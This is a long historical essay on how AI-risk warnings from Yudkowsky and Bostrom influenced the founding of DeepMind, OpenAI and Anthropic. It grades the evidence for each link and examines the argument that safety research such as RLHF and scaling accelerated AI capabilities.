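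Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he should know why he started it. He had no part in founding DeepMind, so he was repeating what he had heard about that. He may also have been taunting Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less accused Altman and his peers of dooming humanity. Smoking Robot interpreted the post as a retort.

Fifteen days later, Altman gave the credit to Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman texts Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces a private message in which he told Musk, "i dont think openai would have happened without you". Both statements can be true, since a new laboratory needs ideas and money. But Altman was trying to placate Musk at the time, so neither remark is a neutral account of the history.

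The table below breaks the story into links and grades the evidence for each. "Documented" means somebody wrote the link down at the time, and "remembered" means people told it years later. "Inferred" means the link fits the known facts but has no direct evidence.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 makes Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, take superintelligence seriously | Remembered |
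| In 2010 Yudkowsky introduces Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel | Remembered |
| DeepMind gets its first money because of that introduction | Inferred |
| Musk reads *Superintelligence* and warns the public about AI in 2014 | Documented |
| The book is what first made Musk afraid of AI | Inferred, and doubtful |
| Altman argues in 2015 that AI is a threat to humanity, and then that someone other than Google should build it first | Documented |
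| A quarrel with Larry Page of Google drives Musk to act | Remembered, with conflicting dates |
| Musk backs OpenAI because he thinks AI may threaten humanity's existence | Documented |
| Yudkowsky is critical to the decision to start OpenAI | Remembered, by Altman |

### Yudkowsky and DeepMind's first money

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg, a computer scientist who had popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", was their connection to the people around Yudkowsky. He had heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, and the talk made him take superintelligence seriously.

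But in 2000 Yudkowsky still hoped to bring about the Singularity within ten years, and was not warning anybody about it. If his talk set Legg on the path to DeepMind, the credit or blame belongs to his early enthusiasm rather than his later warnings.

Legg has also described another starting point, telling TIME that he first made his forecast about AGI while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university, and began a doctorate in 2003. Kurzweil's book also influenced Shivon Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board. She testified in 2026 that she had discovered it at 13 and read it 10 to 15 times, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Kurzweil was mostly hopeful about machines that surpass people, so ambitious readers could come to believe in AGI without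 Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Legg did come to share their fear. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. By then he was working on AGI at DeepMind.

Yudkowsky's link to DeepMind's funding came through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that his institute held for people who expected smarter-than-human machines. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis speaking there in August 2010 about different approaches to building AGI. Legg had brought him. According to *Book review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a major donor to the institute. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, later invested $2.25 million in DeepMind.

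The introduction probably mattered less than this sequence suggests. Legg and Hassabis had already decided to build AGI, had come to America to raise money, and had gone to the summit to meet Thiel. Hassabis was speaking at a conference held by an institute Thiel supported, so he might well have reached Thiel some other way.

Founders Fund also had its own reasons to invest. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, credits the deal to Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm who championed it when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such improbable bets. According to Mallaby's book, Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind in late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. This is more like the behavior of a contrarian investor than of someone who had bought a stake to keep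 watch over a dangerous technology, who would have had little reason to stop because the idea was becoming popular.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had alarmed, is a better example of an investor who took the warnings seriously. But his fund missed DeepMind's first round of investment. It joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn explained this under the heading *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting an online post that had given the impression that he was there from the beginning.

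Hassabis came to AGI through chess, video games and neuroscience, and wanted it mainly as a tool for solving scientific problems. Mallaby writes that he was never part of the Singularity crowd, though he shared its preference for a single AGI project.

Altman's claim about DeepMind is therefore true in a modest sense. Yudkowsky helped two of its founders reach Thiel, whom they were already trying to meet. He could because Thiel knew him and his institute ran the right conference, but it is hard to say how much he owed that position to his warnings and how much to his earlier enthusiasm for AI.

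### What Musk and Altman believed before OpenAI

The case for OpenAI is much stronger, because its founders put their reasons in writing.

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That autumn he called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction loosely based on Bostrom's ideas, records that he also gave $10 million for research into the danger. Journalists connected these fears with OpenAI long before anyone went to court. In *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, Clancy (2017) wrote that Musk's view of AI had prompted him to donate millions to OpenAI.

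But Musk was worried about AI before he read *Superintelligence*. He tried to buy DeepMind, in which he already owned a small stake, in early 2014, months before the book came out, and said he wanted to protect the technology for humanity's sake. The book gave him a fuller argument and something to recommend to the public, but it can't have been the source of his concern. He may have absorbed Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's earlier work through friends such as Thiel, with whom he had run PayPal, though this is a guess.

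Altman's interest in AI also came before the book. In a blog post in early 2014, he named AI as a trend that people were probably neglecting, and he was more excited than afraid. But a year later, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought some other disasters, such as the spread of an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

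Bostrom built his definition of existential risk on this distinction. Altman also repeated Bostrom's point that a machine could kill people in pursuit of resources, without hating them. He told readers that *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

*Machine intelligence, part 2* (Altman, 2015) argued for government regulation, though Altman thought superhuman machines were probably still decades away. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, for reading drafts of both posts.

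These acknowledgements are the best written evidence of a direct connection between Yudkowsky's institute and Altman in the year of OpenAI's founding. There was also a social connection. Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of a biography of Altman, describes Thiel as a mentor to both Altman and Yudkowsky. None of this proves that Yudkowsky was "critical" to Altman's decision, but it makes Altman's later statement more believable, because Altman knew the argument, accepted much of it in public and showed his drafts to someone whose job was to make it.

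### How the fear became a plan to build AI

On 25 May 2015, about three months after the blog posts, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, but the researchers would earn about what they could at a startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

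The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives* (Habryka, 2024), a collection of messages released through Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI. Oliver Habryka used AI to transcribe them, then checked every email against the originals. The collection's main weakness is that two hostile parties chose what to publish. It also leaves out phone calls and dinners, and several emails refer to conversations that left no record.

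Altman's email is the most important document in the case, because in it he turns a warning into a reason to compete. He reasoned in three sentences that if the first superintelligence might decide humanity's future, and nobody could prevent its arrival, it mattered a great deal who built it.

Altman was also asking a rich man for help, and he knew what that man feared. A good salesman would have framed the idea the same way even if he wasn't worried himself. But Altman had already published his own fears in February, so he did not invent them for this email.

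Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would aim to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed a governing board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The board would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer was not obvious. Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but thought they should release it only once the laboratory was under way. Musk's whole reply was "Agree on all".

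The delay over the letter shows that by June Altman put regulation second to building the technology, though in March he had presented it as the main response to the danger.

Over the following months the two men added some protections. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of the trial exhibits for The Verge, describes an October email in which Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members. In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board of directors to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

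Musk gave the clearest statement of motive. Also in November, he wrote to Altman that he would give the project whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", he explained, "then action should follow belief". He had hoped to keep his involvement quiet, and expected the news to shock people.

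Musk wrote this privately to a partner who had already agreed to the project, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. That makes the message very strong evidence of his motive. He does not mention Bostrom or Yudkowsky in it, and neither name appears in the other 2015 emails in Habryka's collection. But "existential threat" was close to Bostrom's term, and Musk had recommended Bostrom's book a year earlier.

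OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. Three days earlier, Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Both drafts set the goal of benefiting humanity as a whole, and Altman's added that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", but neither mentioned extinction. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. In November he had insisted on advertising $1 billion in funding so that the laboratory would not sound hopeless next to Google or Facebook.

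The mission seems to have helped with recruitment. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He said the new recruits were cheerful about it, and joked that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. OpenAI's first offers were for $175,000 a year, and it added $100,000 to each the day after the launch. One founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. The founding team also received shares in Y Combinator, but some of them still gave up a great deal of money.

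It is harder to tell which part of the mission appealed to them. A researcher might have wanted to prevent extinction, publish openly, keep power away from Google, or work with the others who had signed up. Brockman agreed in court that some recruits had been eager to meet Musk.

The founders knew the argument about superintelligence. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning that making AI open source would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. The sender's name is redacted in the court copy, but Internal Tech Emails publishes a version signed by Hassabis. The sender recommended an essay criticising OpenAI's approach, which Scott Alexander, a well-known LessWrong writer, had published on his blog Slate Star Codex a few days after OpenAI's launch.

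Sutskever replied to his colleagues within an hour of Musk forwarding the email. He summarised the essay as a worry about a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden jump to superhuman ability. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing research was useful for recruitment in the meantime, to which Musk answered "Yup."

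Within a month of OpenAI's founding, the heads of both laboratories were using arguments from Yudkowsky's circle. Hassabis used them to criticise OpenAI and Sutskever used them to justify more secrecy, but neither treated them as a reason to stop.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gives a simpler explanation of why OpenAI exists. He used to be close friends with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and they argued about AI at Page's house. Page looked forward to digital superintelligence. When Musk worried about what would happen to people, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over digital forms of life.

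According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* on 28 April 2026 that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He had given much the same explanation to the television host Tucker Carlson in 2023, the year before he sued, so he did not invent it for the trial.

A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes a fuller account from The New York Times. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen as Page described a future in which people merged with machines and different kinds of intelligence competed for resources. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. He later called Page's insult "the last straw".

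Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument to 2013. If it took place at the party in July 2015, the insult can only have strengthened Musk's resolve, because he had already accepted Altman's plan for a laboratory that June. If it took place in 2013, it could explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind in early 2014, but it came two years before OpenAI. The two men may have had the same argument more than once, and Musk may be remembering several evenings as one.

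The story is good evidence that Musk thought Page, the head of Google, was careless about human survival. It does little to show that one remark led to the founding of OpenAI, because Altman made the first recorded proposal and did not mention Page in his emails of May and June.

Musk and Page were arguing about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans. Bostrom and the young Yudkowsky had discussed a similar question on a mailing list in 1998. By the 2010s, people with enough money to act on their answers were debating such questions.

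### The meeting at SpaceX

When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he asked for an oversight committee to make sure the company used AI safely. He invited Musk to join it, partly to avoid hard feelings over the failed bid. The committee met at SpaceX in August 2015, and Reid Hoffman also attended.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited both men in good faith, and felt that they had used what they heard of DeepMind's plans to double-cross him. The emails support part of this complaint. Musk had agreed to Altman's plan on 24 June, about two months before he hosted the meeting, so he was helping to supervise one laboratory while preparing to fund its competitor.

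What he learned there is less clear. He may have decided that DeepMind was further ahead than he had thought, or that the committee would never be able to overrule Google. *Book review* calls the oversight plan "a complete failure" and notes that no such committee exists today. If Musk foresaw that failure, he had an honest reason to look for another way to influence AI. If he had already decided to compete, the meeting gave him an excuse and some useful information. No published email from August 2015 settles the question.

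### What the trial established

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He argued that he had given at least $38 million to a charity and that its leaders had turned it into a business. Microsoft was also a defendant. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and produced hundreds of pages of exhibits and several days of testimony from the founders.

The trial ended without a decision on what the founders had promised or intended. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for filing his claims. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found substantial evidence for the verdict and had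 been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk promised to appeal.

The judge had also told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and barred discussion of existential threats, the subject most relevant here. Musk sometimes got around her warning. He testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

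Musk and Altman both testified under oath, but each had strong reasons to make his motives sound noble. Musk's claim depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity with a serious public purpose, and he wanted more than $150 billion in damages. Altman had to show that OpenAI had stayed true to that purpose while becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

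Each man also had a reason to make the other look greedy. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". While the jury was out of the room, the judge observed that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

For these reasons the emails of 2015 deserve more weight than anything the founders said in 2026. The testimony is most useful where it contradicts a witness's own interests or gives context for a document. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that Savitt cross-examined Musk about tax deductions for his donations and about emails in which Musk had considered making OpenAI an ordinary company. In one of these emails, from 20 November 2015, Musk told Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is the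 usual legal form for a large American business. Musk clearly cared about the mission, but three weeks before the launch he did not think it required a purely charitable structure.

### Rivalry, resentment and control

The same documents contain several less flattering explanations for OpenAI.

Musk distrusted Hassabis. His first idea for the new laboratory's name was "Freemind", meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Mallaby reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, and that his evidence included *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had once worked on. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Altman also seemed worried about Google reaching AGI first.

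The concern behind the insults was reasonable, because Hassabis did hope that one elite group would build AGI, and Google now owned the group he led. But Musk had admired Hassabis and invested in his company, and turned against him only after DeepMind rejected his bid. Mallaby thinks Musk was still bitter a year later. On this reading, Musk objected to a single powerful laboratory mainly because he didn't own it.

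His behaviour in 2017 supports that suspicion. The founders had realised that a charity could not raise enough money for the computers they needed, so they discussed creating a company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to have initial control of it. One draft gave him 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he had feared Hassabis would create one.

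Musk answered that he had had enough and threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018. Altman later testified about a "particularly hair-raising moment" in these talks. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), the others had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and he said perhaps he should pass it to his children.

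In the same 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever also questioned Altman's motives. They told him they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it fitted in with his political goals. Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion, asked in his own journal that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In court he called such entries expressions of frustration, and said the mission had always come first.

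Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, concluded from the trial that love of humanity was not driving any of this. "It's power," he told Axios (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*). His view carries some weight, since his institute works on the dangers of AI and has no reason to protect either side. But most of the evidence about control dates from 2017, when OpenAI was two years old and its founders were negotiating over shares, and their motives may have changed by then. The evidence from 2015 is more mixed. Musk called governance "critical" that October, but he said this was because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

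Commenters on *OpenAI Email Archives* disagree about how much Musk's stated reasons mattered. One guesses that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else. On this view, if Page had never insulted him, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, which would explain why he put so little effort into improving DeepMind from within. Another thinks history "turned on a knife edge", and that a clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented the split.

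The emails seem to fit the first commenter's theory better, since they discuss recruitment, pay, publicity and legal structure far more than how to make a superhuman machine safe. A founder whose only concern was extinction would probably have asked sooner how a second laboratory could reduce the danger. Musk evidently had some doubts. When he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer in April 2016, he described the goal as safe AGI and added that he hoped they were not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

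The warnings are still part of the explanation, alongside ambition and rivalry. To want to be the one who builds AGI, a person must first believe that it is the most important thing in the world. Musk could fear a dictatorship under Hassabis only because he thought that whoever controlled the first AGI might control everything else. Bostrom had described that possibility, which he called a decisive strategic advantage, in the book that both Musk and Altman recommended. Kurzweil and science fiction had spread similar ideas, and Musk had other sources too, including Hassabis himself. Still, the record shows that the warnings were among the reasons OpenAI's two most important founders acted, whether or not someone else would have started a similar company without such warnings.

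## The view that safety researchers sped up the technology they feared

Some of the researchers who built the models at the laboratory Musk and Altman founded had gone into AI because they feared it might destroy humanity. On this view, the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky had their greatest effect through these researchers, whose attempts to make AI safe also made it more capable and easier to sell.

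Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the fullest account in *What just happened?*, a history he posted on LessWrong in the summer of 2026. He argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used "alignment research" as a reason to build stronger systems until the term lost most of its meaning. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power. He includes himself in the criticism. Prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he once voted down a post on this subject, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating the company.

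### Who the warnings drew in

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing alignment research by 2013. In October 2013, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation that fills 62 pages. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time.

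These contacts are better documented than Yudkowsky's influence on Altman, but they don't prove that Amodei would otherwise have stayed out of AI. One commenter on Ngo's history remembers Amodei staying up late to write code, excited to find that he might be really good at machine learning.

### Teaching machines what people want

Amodei explained his reasons for working on safety in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of an interview. He said an intelligent system makes predictions, acts on them and pursues complex goals. Researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, because many problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. If machines became very good at both while engineers had little practice at specifying complex goals, the engineers might get those goals wrong when it mattered most. He wanted research on goals to catch up.

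RLHF was his example. He, Christiano and their colleagues had just published experiments in which people watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

Amodei also thought that safety research should be valuable as ordinary machine-learning research, because practical results would show researchers whether they were making progress. His interviewer asked why altruists needed to do this work if companies also wanted machines that did what people asked. Amodei answered that companies would invest too little in it, because most of the benefits would come in the long run. RLHF turned out to be a poor example of this, because OpenAI was using it in a hugely popular product five years later.

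Christiano regarded RLHF as a first step towards "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising machines that know more than people do. His colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed one such method, in which two AIs debate a question and a person judges. Ngo complains that the researchers perfected the first step and never really reached the next. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the comments that it made sense to start with the simple method, because otherwise nobody could tell whether debate added anything to plain human feedback.

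Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky himself had praised one of OpenAI's follow-up papers, in which researchers trained models to summarise text. He liked that they had measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too hard. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time". If the most pessimistic of the field's founders saw merit in the work, it was probably not obviously reckless to do it.

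### The scaling of GPT-3

Researchers could learn only so much about human values from simulated robots. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving put the same reasoning more bluntly to Mallaby, saying that the early models would not follow instructions, so the team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

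GPT-2, released that year, had 1.5 billion parameters. Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to train its successor on all 10,000 processors of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to supply. Until then, researchers had considered a few dozen processors a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that its lead would give it time for safety work. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

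The resulting model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI opened it to developers in June 2020, and Hao writes that Amodei and others felt Altman had made the release inevitable while letting them believe they had a say. The plan to build quickly and release slowly required the safety researchers to have control over releases, which they lacked.

Larger models also helped OpenAI raise money. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. According to Hao, Gates was the last senior figure at Microsoft with doubts about investing in OpenAI, and the demonstration eased his doubts enough for the first $1 billion deal to go ahead.

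Mallaby names Christiano, Amodei and Irving as supporters of the "aggressive scaling" that Mallaby thinks started the race. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. Ngo still faults him for never criticising OpenAI in public while he worked there, because Christiano's good reputation made the company's plans look safer.

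In January 2020 Amodei, the physicist Jared Kaplan and several colleagues published what became known as the scaling laws paper. They had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as its builders add parameters, text and computing power. For the number of parameters, the rule was roughly:

Prediction error = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076

With enough text to learn from, a model ten times larger would have about 16% less error. A company could now estimate the gain from a larger model before paying for it. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

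Ngo originally cited its publication as proof that Amodei would publish even research that plainly sped up AI. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing them at all. Ngo withdrew the accusation. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about the rest of his history, which often infers people's motives from their organisations' actions.

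Irving brought the enthusiasm for large models to DeepMind when he moved there in October 2019. He circulated a memo called "Language Is Enough", which he had written at OpenAI. Hassabis had thought language was of limited use to a machine with no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that people have that experience and have already put what they learned from it into words. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of the chatbot Sparrow.

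Ngo recalls colleagues arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual method, reinforcement learning in games and simulations. He doubts they were sincere, because safety researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models. But Marks still thinks language models were the safer choice.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browsed the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment research, on the theory that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton. Another OpenAI researcher says in the comments that, at the time, he told everyone involved that it was obviously a bad argument.

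Ngo says ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code. This is the most direct link in his history between a project justified as safety research and the product that set off the rush of 2023. But he is relying on his own and a colleague's memories. Honest answers also have commercial value, and Schulman, who mainly worked on reinforcement learning, might well have built something similar without the safety argument.

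Before ChatGPT came out, Hilton published a partial defence of OpenAI on LessWrong. He argued that its leaders did care about existential risk, and that their disagreements with critics were largely about facts. For example, the leaders thought AI would probably improve gradually, and that experiments on capable models would help solve alignment. Hilton also thought the company should do more alignment work. His defence explains why a worried person might join OpenAI, but it does not address whether that person's research would speed up the competition.

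### Cautious people at the frontier

Many safety researchers also believed that if someone was going to build AGI, careful people should be among the builders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant bought some influence over OpenAI, but it also helped sustain a competitor to DeepMind and made OpenAI more respectable to people who feared AI. Karnofsky had a conflict of interest, because he shared a house with Amodei and Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married.

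At the time, Amodei hoped to prevent a race by getting laboratories to cooperate. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave a presentation to the company's executives and suggested that OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

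Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is Hedley's side of the story, told years later, but it suggests that OpenAI's safety staff had thought of an alternative to racing when there were far fewer laboratories to bring together. They lacked the authority to pursue it, and their technical work kept strengthening the company that had turned it down.

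Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They distrusted Altman and wanted to put safety first, but Hao writes that they also wanted more control over how AI developed. "We're on a clock," one of those who left told her. They were in a hurry because of their own research. Amodei, Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish had all worked on the scaling laws paper, and the scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so a new company had to start soon.

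The early money came from people who shared their fears. Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier put money into DeepMind, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and so did Moskovitz, on Karnofsky's advice. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million for non-voting shares. The warnings explain these early investments much better than they explain Thiel's stake in DeepMind. Amazon, which later invested $8 billion, had ordinary commercial reasons.

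At first Anthropic tried to limit its effect on the race. It held back Claude, and in March 2023 it said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. A month later, TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time.

Even Anthropic's early safety research required building a better product. In its first paper, the company said it wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No suitable assistant was available to study, so it made one. Ngo finds it absurd to call building Claude's predecessor a direct attack on the alignment problem. The researchers justified the work by saying that earlier alignment research had been speculative or had used very specialised systems, and that they could now test their ideas on a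 general one.

Amodei has said Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by setting an example of caution that rivals feel pressure to copy. In September 2023 the company published a policy that tied the release of stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. The British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

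### The overhang argument

Some researchers went further and argued that faster progress now would itself make the future safer. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in ability. The argument runs like this:

1. AI's ability depends on how much computing power developers use, as well as on their methods.
2. Computing power gets cheaper every year, whether or not anybody trains large models.
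3. If cautious developers hold back, unused potential therefore builds up.
4. Someone will eventually use it, and AI will then improve very quickly.
5. Fast improvement is more dangerous than gradual improvement, because researchers and governments have less time to learn from systems that are nearly dangerous.
6. It is therefore safer to use up the potential now.

Christiano applied this reasoning to money and public understanding as well as computing. He thought that underestimating language models and investing little in them would leave "dry tinder" that could catch fire later. He preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He defended RLHF partly on these grounds and wrote that avoiding it would have hidden what the models could do and made later progress more abrupt.

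Ngo starts from the simpler assumption that earlier work lets people do more later. The overhang argument works only if something else limits progress in the meantime. But safety researchers found reasons to loosen nearly every possible limit, including algorithms, investment, public awareness and even American visas for AI researchers. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever nobody in the field has yet decided to work on.

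The supply of computer chips was the most plausible limit, but it grew in response to demand. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of America's real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. He remembers Altman using the overhang argument to justify fast progress. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, and he stopped believing that Altman had meant the argument.

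Ngo also thinks the argument conflicts with a newer fear in the safety community, that AI could soon improve itself very quickly through better software alone. If that happened, he argues, all the work people justified as reducing the hardware overhang would only have brought the danger closer.

A commenter on *What just happened?* replied that Ngo had misunderstood the comparison. Supporters of the argument accept that dangerous AI will arrive sooner if people start earlier, but they claim it will then improve more slowly because the world will have fewer chips when it arrives. This would also be true of AIs that improve their own software, since they need chips for their experiments. The reply makes the argument coherent, but the commenter conceded that impressive early models might lead people to build more chips, which would undermine the argument.

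Rough arithmetic suggests that cheaper chips matter less than the argument implies. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a four-year delay creates a fourfold overhang. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 as it had used for GPT-1 in 2018, mostly by running far more processors for longer. Willingness to spend was therefore the larger source of potential jumps, as Christiano recognises in his version of the argument. But early success with language models helped to set off one of the largest investment booms in history, rather than using up that willingness.

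Christiano later wrote that the overhang effect seemed to have been real. He guessed that the effect outweighed all the extra safety work the community could have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's other work, thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who once found the arguments extremely convincing, now doubts that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster.

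### Was the safety work worth the speed?

Marks told Ngo that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and that he would have to rethink his own career if those choices had made the world worse. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more commercially valuable. He thinks this was inevitable because many of the faults that put customers off are alignment problems.

The overlap has some experimental support. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety tests it examined were highly correlated with models' general ability, according to a co-author in the same discussion. A company that improves its score on one of those tests may simply have built a more capable model.

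Marks asks what today's AI would be like if nobody had done this work. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They also write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected but attributes most of them to luck. Neither can prove his case without knowing who else would have built such models and how carefully.

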